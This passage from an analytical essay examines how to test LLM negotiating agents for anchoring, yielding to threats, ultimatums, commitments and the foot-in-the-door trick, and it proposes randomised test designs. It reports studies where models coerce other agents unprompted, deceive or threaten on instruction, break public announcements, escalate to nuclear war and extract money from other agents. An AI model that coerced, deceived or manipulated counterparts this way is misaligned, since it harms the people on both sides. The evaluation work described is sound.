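Another problem with the figures from Ríos and colleagues is that their rescaling creates a correlation by itself. To compare games with different costs and values, they rescaled every price so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's value. This means the same random numbers affect both the opening and the final price. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the rescaled prices are 0.75 and 0.63. With a cost of 40 and a value of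 80, they are 0.25 and 0.13. Across all the costs and values in the experiment, the correlation would be above 0.9, even though neither original price changed.

If openings instead varied between 50 and 60, and final prices varied independently between 40 and 50, the rescaled correlation would still be between 0.5 and 0.6. The sellers often opened at 50, so the real games may be closer to the first case. Because rescaling can create a correlation between unrelated prices, the rise from GPT-4's 0.716, which is for unscaled prices, to Gemini's 0.91 doesn't show that newer models are more anchored.

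*When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows how much a hidden cause can raise the correlation between opening offers and outcomes. Its agents bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. In the 1,080 negotiations that the buyer opened, the correlation between the first and final quantity was 0.911, but it was 0.349 among buyers with high demand and 0.310 among those with low demand. Much of the overall correlation arose because buyers with high demand asked for more goods and got more.

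The correlation for payments fell less, from 0.862 to 0.687 and 0.628. Anchoring may explain some of the remaining correlation. But these negotiations still mix nine models and four patience settings, and patience could also produce a correlation if patient buyers both open lower and hold out longer. Mixing high- and low-demand buyers can also hide a correlation. When the seller opened, without knowing the demand, the correlation for payments was 0.381 overall but 0.725 with high-demand buyers and 0.478 with low-demand ones.

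### A test with a random opening

Researchers can rule out these explanations by choosing the opening offer at random. For a seller agent, the test could go like this:

1. The tester gives the agent an item that costs it 40 and says that the principal wants the highest possible price and values a failed sale at zero.
2. A program plays a buyer who values the item at 60. It opens at 20, 30 or 40, with equal probability.
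3. The agent's own instructions explain that a random draw produced the first offer, that the offer says nothing about the buyer's limit, and that the buyer's later offers will be the same whichever number comes up.
4. The program then offers 44, 47, 50 and 52, in the same words every time. It accepts any asking price at or below the next offer on this list.
5. The tester plots the final price against the opening and measures the slope of the line, which is the change in price for each unit of change in the opening.

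The last part of step 3 is necessary because a jump from 20 to 44 looks like a bigger concession than a jump from 40 to 44. An unbiased agent might otherwise take it as a sign that the buyer is eager. Three possible sellers would give these average prices:

| Random opening | Unanchored seller | Partly anchored seller | Seller that goes halfway from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 47 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
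| 40 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| Slope | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A buyer who opens at 20 instead of 40 against the partly anchored seller saves 4, or a fifth of the surplus. A correlation can't provide this figure, because it measures how closely the prices follow a line, not how steep it is. If the prices for the three openings lay exactly on a line rising from 49.5 to 50.5, the correlation would be perfect, but the buyer could gain only 1.

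If prices scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5, the tester can estimate the slope to within about 0.05 either way from 600 negotiations, but only to within about 0.12 from 100. Some agents may walk away after an offer of 20, so the tester should compare average profits as well as prices, counting each failed sale as zero profit.

Repeating the test without step 3 would show how much of the response is reasonable. Suppose the slope is 0.35 when the agent doesn't know about the draw and 0.2 when it does. The difference of 0.15 is a response to information the agent thought the offer contained, and the remaining 0.2 is bias. This assumes that the agent understood and believed the explanation, which the tester can check by asking it afterwards where the first offer came from.

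The tester should also repeat the test with costs of 35 and 45, because an agent that always returns to the same price would get a slope of zero on the main test without bargaining well. The agent's price ought to rise with its cost.

Researchers should fix all of these choices before the first run. To show that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions about the same effect, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested nine models for anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, anchor, question and rule for handling outliers.

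### How close published studies have come

No published study appears to have combined all these steps, though several have carried out some of them. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* set the seller's first price for a camera at either $550 or $520. Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the buyer, paid an average of $444.60 after the higher opening and $432.10 after the lower one, a slope of 0.42. The slope was 0.49 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 0.18 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models are old, the test used only two openings, and a buyer would normally treat a seller's first price as a clue to what the camera is worth.

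Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told some sellers to open above their target price and let others choose their own opening price. They ran 322 negotiations in each condition, over the same 161 items from Craigslist listings. In a third condition, they also told the buyer about the seller's tactic. The results below show how much more the buyer paid than when the seller chose its own opening price, as a share of the gap between the two sides' target prices.

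| Buyer | Not told of the tactic | Told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ | 18% | 0% |

The warning helped o1 and QwQ, the two models trained to reason at length, and QwQ also resisted better without it. But the sellers still chose their own numbers, and the instruction they received may have changed how hard they bargained afterwards. In one example, over an apartment, the seller's opening offer rose by $200, from $2,550 to $2,750, and the final price rose by $300, from $2,150 to $2,450. The first number alone probably didn't cause the whole increase, though a single pair of negotiations proves little, especially since the agents' personalities were chosen at random.

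In TERMS-Bench, the closest existing setup, Zhang and colleagues already randomise how harsh the program's first offer is. They record this setting, but the agent can't see it. If the lowest allowed price is 20, a program buying with a limit of 60 opens at 52 on the mildest setting and 28 on the harshest, before noise and adjustments for urgency and stance. With a limit of 50, it would open at 44 or 26. The first offer therefore still gives some information about the limit.

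The program's later offers also start from its first one. After three typical concessions, a buyer that opened at 52 has reached about 57, and one that opened at 28 has reached about 47. Even an unbiased seller would often get less from the second buyer. To turn TERMS-Bench into the randomised test, researchers would have to choose the opening offer at random, independently of the program's limit, fix the schedule of later offers, and tell the agent that the opening was random.

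## Testing how agents respond to threats

An agent that gives in to a threat may be acting sensibly, because ignoring a threat can do real damage. Giving in is rational when

drop in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the demand + cost of inviting further demands

Suppose a customer demands a $1,000 refund it isn't owed and threatens to publish a complaint that would cost the agent's principal $5,000. Assume that paying removes the risk. If there is a 10% chance that the customer will follow through, refusing costs $500 on average, so the agent should refuse. At 30%, refusing costs $1,500 on average, so the agent should pay if it expects further demands to cost less than $500. If no further demands will follow, the two choices cost the same at 20%.

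The value of paying depends on how much it lowers the risk. A spiteful customer might publish the complaint 30% of the time after a refusal and 25% of the time after a refund. The $1,000 refund then lowers the risk by only five percentage points, which is worth $250. If the customer has already published the complaint and can't take it down, paying achieves nothing.

The cost of further demands is harder to estimate. If an agent pays every time, and each payment has a one in three chance of bringing another demand for $1,000, its payments will average $1,500 in total, which cancels the whole benefit of paying at 30%.

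If publishing the complaint would cost the customer $600 in time and legal risk, and the customer follows through on 30% of refusals, each refusal costs it $180 on average. A payment earns it $1,000, so making the threat is profitable if the agent gives in more than about 15% of the time. The same threat may then work on other agents that run on the same model, so a principal that considers only its own losses will tend to pay more readily than is good for the model's other users.

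One argument for agents that never give in is that people have no reason to threaten an agent they know will never pay. But some threateners won't know this or won't believe it, and others will have already bound themselves to follow through. Never paying is also dangerous when the threatened harm is very large. If the customer could do $1 million of damage, paying $1,000 to prevent it is worthwhile whenever the chance that they would carry out the threat is above 0.1%, leaving aside the risk of further demands.

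### Counting both kinds of error

A good test has to include credible threats as well as empty ones, and count both the empty threats that the agent pays and the credible ones that it refuses. Suppose a tester sends equal numbers of threats with a 10% and a 30% chance of being carried out, using the amounts above and ruling out further demands. Paying at 10% wastes $500, because the agent spends $1,000 to avoid an average loss of $500. Refusing at 30% also wastes $500, because the agent saves $1,000 and loses $1,500 on average. Four possible agents would score as follows:

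| Agent | Pays at 10% | Pays at 30% | Average loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 100% | 100% | $250 |
| Never pays | 0% | 0% | $250 |
| Pays half the time, whatever the evidence | 50% | 50% | $250 |
| Usually tells the threats apart | 20% | 80% | $100 |

An agent that never pays would get a perfect score if the test included only the 10% threats, as would an agent that always pays if it included only the 30% threats. The result also depends on the assumption about further demands. If each payment led to further demands worth $200, the agent that always pays would lose an average of $350, compared with $150 for the agent that never pays.

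The agent needs some evidence of how likely each threat is to be carried out. The tester could use the same wording every time and vary only the customer's record, so that one customer has carried out 30 of its last 100 threats that were refused and another has carried out 10. The agent should also know how often those customers carried out their threats after being paid, since otherwise it can't work out how much paying lowers the risk.

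In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) built 101 scenarios that could serve as a model for part of such a test. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal really cares about. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. Every scenario also comes with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Unlike an empty threat, a pointless threat may well be carried out, but it would do the target no harm, so the agent should refuse however likely the threatener is to follow through.

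In preliminary trials, some models seemed never to give in to any threat. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to their prompts to get more varied and discriminating behaviour. These models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so current ones may do better. The trials still show why it is useful to include pointless threats. Without them, a tester might mistake an agent that gives in to 40% of all threats, harmful or pointless, for a fairly careful one.

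The team's explanation is that the models' training text contains very few pointless threats. If a character in a story threatens to bake extremely salty bread, the other character probably has a reason to mind.

The scenarios leave sums of money blank, so a tester could hold the demand at $1,000 and raise the harm step by step. If there is a 30% chance of harm, and paying would remove that risk without leading to further demands, the agent should start paying once the harm exceeds about $3,300. An agent whose answers don't change with the size of the harm is probably reacting to the form of the message.

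### Threats, warnings and offers

Testers also need a rule for deciding which messages are threats. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" as a threat. It does not count an aggressive tone alone, and it counts a remark that the talks may fail only if the sender uses that prospect as leverage. A buyer who mentions that another shop charges 45 may just be describing its outside option, and a seller with a policy of refusing threats will lose sales if it also refuses to respond to such remarks.

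An offer can involve the same sums as a threat. An agent might pay $1,000 to prevent a $5,000 loss or to buy a service worth $5,000. The difference is in what each payment encourages, since a firm known for accepting good offers will receive more of them and one known for giving in to threats will be threatened more often. An agent that can't tell the two apart will either encourage threats or turn down good business. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a forthcoming paper by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, as a study of how agents reason about both.

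Agents are likely to face threats even from counterparts that nobody has told to make them. In Manager Coercion Bench, a test that the group Compassion in Machine Learning released in July 2026, a model needs another agent to do a small office task, and the agent politely refuses. Although the model's instructions don't ask it to apply pressure, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened the other agent's standing or existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Two Claude models almost never did. The designers chose a situation likely to provoke threats, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. When they added an instruction not to coerce, threats of this kind disappeared. But a principal can give that instruction only to its own agent, not to its counterpart's.

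### A scheduling negotiation

Smith and colleagues tested what threats achieve by having two AI assistants arrange a one-hour meeting between their principals, who led teams in the same organisation. Each assistant could see only its own principal's calendar. Each principal's preferred slot clashed with something in the other's calendar, and exactly one of the eight possible slots suited both principals.

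In the baseline runs, both assistants proposed their principal's preferred slot and described their preferences honestly. They almost always settled on the slot that suited both. In the other runs, one assistant (the influencer) had instructions to win its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. It had two extra tools for coercion. It could file a review of the other principal, which that person's managers would see and which it could not withdraw, or report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get that assistant suspended.

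Six models took turns as the influencer. The target, either a different model or a copy of the influencer, was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini. Each condition had about 2,000 runs or more. In the table, the first figure is the share of runs in which the influencer got its preferred slot, and the second is the share that ended without a deal.

| Condition | All targets | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 mini |
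|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 8% / 0% |
| Persuasion | 36.3% / 34.9% | 1% / 62% | 47% / 23% | 62% / 19% |
| Deception | 69.7% / 13.4% | 53% / 25% | 82% / 2% | 84% / 6% |
| Coercion | 53.5% / 44.7% | 13% / 83% | 79% / 20% | 73% / 26% |

The researchers gave the influencer 1 point for its preferred slot, half a point for another slot that its principal could accept, and nothing for a costly slot or no deal. Its average was 0.51 in the baseline, 0.54 with coercion and 0.78 with deception. Failed negotiations cancelled most of what the influencer gained from coercion.

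Results differed widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Based on the table, an influencer using coercion scored about 0.8 against Gemma and 0.74 against GPT-5.4 mini, but only about 0.15 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A self-interested counterpart would therefore do better by threatening Gemma or GPT-5.4 mini than by negotiating honestly with them, but worse by threatening Claude.

Claude's resistance didn't get its principal a good meeting. If the target's result is scored on the same scale, the score for Claude's principal fell from about half a point in the baseline to almost zero, much like the score for Gemma's. Claude's principal lost the meeting, while Gemma's had to give up a booked hour. The benefit of Claude's refusals would come later, if counterparts learned that threatening it doesn't work.

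Lying to Claude did help the influencer. Claude accepted the influencer's preferred slot in 53% of the deception runs, and the influencer scored about 0.64, compared with 0.5 when it negotiated honestly. Smith and colleagues conclude that resistance to open pressure gives little assurance against deception. An agent can recognise a threat from the message itself, but it can't recognise a false statement about someone else's calendar without information that it doesn't have. In three other settings, in which the target had to approve or reject a request, deception again had the largest effect and coercion the smallest.

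The coercion runs aren't directly comparable with the others because they stopped by mistake after 8 messages instead of 12. Every coercion run without a deal reached this limit, so some targets might have given in later. But for threats against Claude to match honest negotiation, Claude would have had to give in in about four in ten of its unfinished runs.

The influencer's instructions in the coercion runs also forbade it to give up its preferred slot, propose alternatives or argue its case. A target might therefore have given in because the influencer wouldn't compromise, rather than because of a threat. The two Claude models that played the influencer almost never made explicit threats, so the coercion figures include many runs without them. To isolate the effect of threats, researchers would need another set of runs with an equally stubborn influencer, the same limit of 8 messages, and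 no threats or tools for punishment.

Even then, the test would measure how often agents comply, not how often they make a mistake. Under the rule for yielding, the target should weigh the loss of an hour against the expected harm from a bad review, but the experiment doesn't assign a value to either. Once the influencer has filed a review that it can't withdraw, giving in can only prevent further harm.

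The threat of a misconduct report raises a further problem because it targets the assistant. An assistant that gives up its principal's time to avoid its own suspension serves its principal badly, unless the suspension would harm the principal more than losing the hour. A test could check for this by making the same demand with a threat against the principal in some runs and against the assistant in others.

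### Deadlock and escalation

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how models respond to threats when much more is at stake. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

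The models rarely backed down. Payne counted 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued long enough to show the response. The opponent de-escalated after only 4 of them. Models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of these. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

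Payne suggests that training may make models unable to surrender, or that they may see any concession as fatal to their reputation. The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that backed down would usually lose territory. Under the rule for yielding, giving in to the demand meant a very large loss, and the scoring gave no separate weight to the lives lost in a nuclear war.

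The 27% rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated on turns that did not follow a threat. If that rate was 15%, the threats may have encouraged some de-escalation, but if it was 40%, they may have discouraged it.

The games offer a rough comparison between more and less credible threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 explicit threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Opponents noted the difference in their written assessments but de-escalated at similar rates, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. This might mean that the models' judgements of credibility had little influence on their choices. But 29% of 34 threats is only about ten cases, so a considerable difference could have gone undetected.

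In one game, Gemini dismissed a threat that turned out to be real. GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took, and it did so again on turn 18. On turn 19, Gemini concluded that its opponent was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which a rule that simulates accidents then escalated to full nuclear war. Gemini's estimate was reasonable given that record, but it was wrong to dismiss the threat just because it was unlikely, since the possible harm was enormous.

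Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 escalate much further and win more often. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and the median of its highest action in each game was nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median rose above a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. The deadlines came with different crisis scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. Testers should run the same scenario with and without a deadline to isolate its effect.

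An agent's behavior in a nuclear war game is weak evidence of how it will handle a refund, especially when the study ran only 21 games and used models that newer ones have replaced. But an agent with the same habits would cause its principal different problems from one that gives in too easily, because it would lose deals and turn disputes into expensive fights. In the scheduling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to this pattern, although it wasn't simply stubborn. In the persuasion runs, it offered the slot that suited both sides 94% of the time, and the influencer often refused it.

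The results of a larger simulation are consistent with Payne's. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark and Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The models played the United States as well as its targets, so the increase may partly reflect more aggressive threats and not just firmer resistance. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its original level, which suggests that the behaviour can be adjusted.

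## Testing how agents respond to ultimatums and commitments

The word "commitment" covers two tactics. In the first, a buyer binds itself, like the buyer in the earlier example who would forfeit 20 if it paid more than 44. In the second, the consistency trick, a buyer tries to bind the seller. It might get the seller to agree to free delivery, then to a longer warranty, and then ask for a discount as if the discount followed from those concessions.

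The right response depends on the tactic. Self-binding changes what the agent can get, so giving in may be its best reply. The consistency trick leaves what the agent can get unchanged, so an agent that grants a request only because of what it has already said has made a mistake.

### Committing first in a game of Chicken

Economists often study self-binding with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose the payoffs are these:

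| | Counterpart yields | Counterpart holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3 each | Agent 2, counterpart 4 |
| Agent holds firm | Agent 4, counterpart 2 | 0 each |

If the counterpart visibly removes its own ability to yield, the agent gets 2 by yielding and 0 by refusing. It should yield, which gives the counterpart 4. But an agent that always yields to such commitments gives every counterpart a reason to make one. If both sides would otherwise have yielded, committing first raises the counterpart's payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers the agent's from 3 to 2.

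*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir on the general advantage of moving first in two-player games. A player who can commit first, including to a random mix of moves, earns at least as much as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. The theorem assumes that the other player makes its best response, so an agent can remove the advantage by sometimes refusing to respond that way.

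Suppose the agent holds firm against a committed counterpart with probability q. Committing then earns the counterpart 4(1 − q) on average. If q is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 each player earns when both yield. The threshold depends on what the counterpart could expect without committing, and 3 each isn't a stable outcome because a player who is sure the other will yield does better by holding firm. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each yields two thirds of the time and earns about 2.67 on average. A counterpart that expects 2.67 will stop committing only when q is above 1/3.

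Each time the agent refuses, it gets 0 instead of 2, and it recovers this loss only if its policy of refusing deters enough other counterparts from committing. The table assumes that every counterpart commits against an agent that always yields, and that those the policy deters go back to yielding, which gives the agent 3.

| How often the agent refuses | Counterpart's average from committing | Agent's average against a commitment | Counterparts it must deter to beat always yielding |
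|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 2 | – |
| 30% of the time | 2.8 | 1.4 | More than 37.5% |
| Always | 0 | 0 | More than 66.7% |

The worse the crash, the less often the agent has to refuse to deter an opponent from committing. If each side loses 100 in a crash, the opponent no longer gains by committing once the agent refuses about 1% of the time, but each refusal then leaves the agent 102 worse off than yielding would.

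This policy, like a policy of refusing threats, deters only counterparts that know about it in advance. A firm whose agents negotiate thousands of times can build a record of refusing, and the benefits of deterrence may then outweigh the losses from those refusals.

### Final offers in the Ultimatum Game

An ultimatum is a simple form of commitment. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder that cares only about money should accept any positive amount. But people often refuse small offers, and human proposers offer slightly more than 40% of the sum on average.

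Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play both proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The prompts varied whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. Each combination had 50 runs. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept rather than responding to actual offers.

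| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Larger stakes made most models less generous. For each tenfold increase in the sum, four models offered 5 to 13 percentage points less. Gemma offered about 6 points more, and GPT-5 mini's offers didn't change. As responders, DeepSeek, Gemma and the smaller Llama accepted lower shares when the stakes were high.

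The type of player mattered even more for some models. Given $10 to divide with another AI, the larger Llama offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. DeepSeek offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. DeepSeek also demanded about 6 points less from an AI proposer than from a human one, so a human proposer could gain by posing as an AI.

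Models lost money as proposers both by offering too little and by offering too much. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder would accept offers of 25% or more and refuse anything less. Under that assumption, GPT-5 mini lost about 92% of the attainable payoff when it advised a person bargaining with another person, because most of its offers were too low to be accepted. The smaller Llama lost about 77% when it played for itself against a person, because it offered far too much.

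A responder facing a single final offer does best with a low minimum, but a low minimum invites low offers from anyone who knows about it. In a sale where the seller's cost is 40 and the surplus is 20, a seller with GPT-5 mini's average minimum would accept a price of about 40.05. A seller with Mistral's average minimum would hold out for about 49.3 and lose any buyer whose final offer was 45. Instructions may change these minimums. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that language models tend to reject low offers unless their prompt tells them to maximise their own payoff.

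Most of the six models are small and old, and the rules of the game guarantee that the offer is final. In ordinary bargaining, "42 or no deal" may be a bluff. A tester could send a seller agent this message in two conditions. In the first, the agent can see that the platform will end the negotiation after its reply. In the second, only the buyer says the offer is final, and the buyer would actually pay up to 52. If the principal cares only about this sale, the agent should accept 42 in the first condition and make a counteroffer in the second. An agent that accepts in both could lose up to 10 on each bluff.

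### What the Chicken scenarios in GT-HarmBench test

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about high-stakes risks, such as an arms race or a data breach that two firms could cover up. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, each of which describes a simple two-player game in words. Each model recommended an action to each side without seeing its recommendation to the other. The pairs of recommendations produced the best total outcome in 61% of cases.

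In the 379 Chicken scenarios, the rate was 77%, ranging from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude Opus 4.5. A high score doesn't show that a model resists pressure. In the Chicken example above, the total is 6 whether both players yield or only one does, so a result of 2 for one side and 4 for the other also counts as best. A third of the benchmark's Chicken scenarios have the same kind of tie.

The team also tested whether commitments improve the results of six models. They added a note to each scenario saying that the other party had signed a binding contract to take a particular action. In Chicken, the contract was to swerve, and the crash rate rose from 6% to 38%. When the note mentioned only a message from the other party saying it would swerve, the crash rate was 26%.

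The models' choices make sense from each side's point of view, because a player who knows that the other must swerve gets 4 by going straight and only 3 by swerving. But each side was told that the other must swerve, and neither was told of any contract of its own. When both relied on this and went straight, they crashed.

This shows that models will often take advantage of a counterpart they believe has to yield. Models that calculate their response to a commitment in this way might also yield to a counterpart that has to go straight, which is what an exploiter wants. Cobben and colleagues didn't test that case, and a model that readily goes straight against an opponent that has to yield might also do so against one that can't.

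### Announcements are not commitments

Other experiments let players announce a move but leave them free to change it. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, models reasoned about commitment, but the two sides moved at the same time, so neither could respond to a move the other had already committed to.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models did not do what they had publicly announced in about 57% of scenarios. A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen to an agent that treats such announcements as binding. In one of its games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal, but if all five order it, each earns 2 instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone ordered the cheap meal.

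Llama 4 Maverick tended to order the cheap meal when others said they would. When it dined with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, while they earned 2.62. With four copies of GPT-5.2, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made Llama's results worse. The losses continued through all ten rounds, even though Llama saw after each one what the others had actually ordered.

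These results concern misplaced trust, and a real commitment is different because it can't be broken. There seems to be no published experiment on how a language model responds when its counterpart visibly binds itself to the aggressive move, which would make commitment the least tested of the main bargaining tactics.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run with the Chicken payoffs above. A program would play the counterpart, and the agent would see one of four things before choosing:

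- no message
- an unsupported statement that the counterpart will hold firm
- confirmation from the platform that the counterpart can't yield
- confirmation from the platform that the counterpart has to yield

In half the runs, the tester would also tell the agent that future counterparts will see its choice. An agent that maximises its payoff should yield to a confirmed commitment in a single game, but might sometimes refuse if future counterparts will see what it does. If the agent yields as often to an unsupported statement of commitment, a counterpart can get the benefit of committing without binding itself. With 400 runs per condition, the tester could estimate the refusal rate to within about 4 or 5 percentage points.

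The tester should also vary the wording and check that no version brings the refusal rate close to zero. If an agent refuses only commitments that mention a contract, a counterpart can describe its commitment as a company policy and get 4 every time.

### Conditional commitments

A sophisticated agent can commit to a bargaining procedure instead of making fixed demands or giving in to whoever commits first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) calls this procedure a program. The program determines what the agent demands and what it does if the talks fail, and it can depend on the other side's program.

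In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. In the sale at 40 and 60, a seller using this program would ask for 60 from a buyer that is certain to give in and would otherwise accept nothing below 50. A buyer that reads the program before committing would gain 10 by paying 50 and nothing by insisting on 44. If the buyer uses the same kind of program, neither side can prove that the other would give in, so they settle at 50.

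Timing can still ruin the deal. If the buyer has already bound itself to pay no more than 44, the seller's program will walk away and the whole surplus of 20 is lost. DiGiovanni therefore also models the period before each side knows the other's program. In this period, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can commit to part of a program and leave the rest open. For example, it might promise to treat both sides by the same rules before it decides on any demands.
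- It can open or close the channel through which it learns about the other side's commitments. An early commitment is less tempting if the other side can't see it, but the other agent may close its channel too, and the two may then lock in incompatible demands.
- It can prepare by thinking further or developing better ways to make and verify commitments.

Based on the model, an agent could use a more selective refusal policy, refusing to yield to counterparts that had a chance to read its policy before they committed and yielding to those that didn't. Refusing to yield to the second group wouldn't deter others who also had no chance to read the policy. But counterparts would then have a reason to avoid reading it, so the agent would need to make it hard for them to fake ignorance.

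DiGiovanni's model allows for damaging conflict because it doesn't require agents to reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, and leaves out reputation. The model is a theory of what agents could do, and no experiment has tested it yet.

Language models also can't commit to a program just by saying they will follow it, because a counterpart may talk them out of it. As with a hard spending cap, the firm would have to enforce the program outside the model, in software that counterparts can inspect. If the policy is to refuse 30% of commitments, the same software could choose at random which ones to refuse.

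### Small agreements that lead to larger ones

Psychologists have long studied the consistency trick, which they call the foot-in-the-door effect. In a classic experiment summarised in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), 52.8% of people who had carried out a small request agreed to a large one, compared with 33.3% of those who had agreed to the small request but never carried it out, and 22.2% of those who received only the large request.

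*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) tested whether language models can persuade each other to hand over money. One model plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser and tries to get as much money as it can. The other plays a savvy consumer who has just won $100 in a lottery and wants to keep it. Each has up to ten turns. A third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reads each reply and counts only money that the consumer unconditionally agrees to hand over. Each of eight models played every other model five times in each role, for a total of 280 games.

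GPT-5.2 kept the most money, losing $4 on average, while Mixtral 8x7B kept the least, losing $37. The paper rated each model separately for extraction and resistance, and every model scored higher on resistance. The paper calls this a defensive advantage, but the result depends on a scoring rule that treats a loss of $50 as a draw. The consumers lost about $20 on average and kept the full $100 in only 29% of games. They were instructed to keep the money, so a preference for fairness doesn't easily excuse these losses.

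Skill at extracting money didn't reliably predict skill at keeping it. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at extraction but fifth at resistance, and GPT-5.2 ranked fifth at extraction. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.33, which wasn't statistically significant. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two skills are independent, but eight models are too few to show this. With that sample, only a correlation above roughly 0.7 would be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that an agent that sells well will also buy carefully.

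Consumers that asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money, while those that refused outright tended to keep slightly less. This doesn't show that refusing is a bad defence, because a consumer facing a more persistent fundraiser has more occasions to refuse and may also end up paying more.

The result most directly relevant to the consistency trick is that the fundraiser took 61.4% of the money on average in games with three or more separate payments, compared with 22.2% in games with a single payment. Sakhawat and Sadab see this as evidence that asking for money in steps works much better than asking once.

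But a game can only join the first group if the consumer has already paid three times. The average payment across the tournament was about $20, so three payments come to $60 and one comes to $20, a gap very close to the reported difference. We would expect this gap even if earlier payments had no influence on later ones. The trick is also supposed to turn a small agreement into a larger one, but payments didn't grow steadily as the games went on. They averaged $19 in the first turn, $20 in the third and $18 after the fifth.

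To find out whether the trick works, a tester would have to choose at random which games open with a small request. A program playing the fundraiser could open with a request for $5 in those games and an unrelated question in the others, then ask for $40 in the same words every time. If agents agree to the $40 in 10% of games after the question and 20% after the small request, the trick has doubled the expected loss on the main request from $4 to $8. The tester should then add whatever the agents lost to the opening request.

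*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used similar comparisons to test the opposite trick, making a large request and then, after the model refuses, a smaller one. The trick raised compliance in some model families and lowered it in others.

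## Testing whether agents believe false claims and sales pressure

A buyer agent can haggle well and still waste its principal's money by believing the seller. Suppose a seller falsely claims that a used laptop has a new battery, and the agent talks the price down from 58 to 50. The laptop would be worth 60 to the principal with a new battery, but it is worth only 30 with the old one. The principal loses 20, but a test that measured only haggling would count the deal as a success. Similarly, in the scheduling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted threats much better than lies about a calendar.

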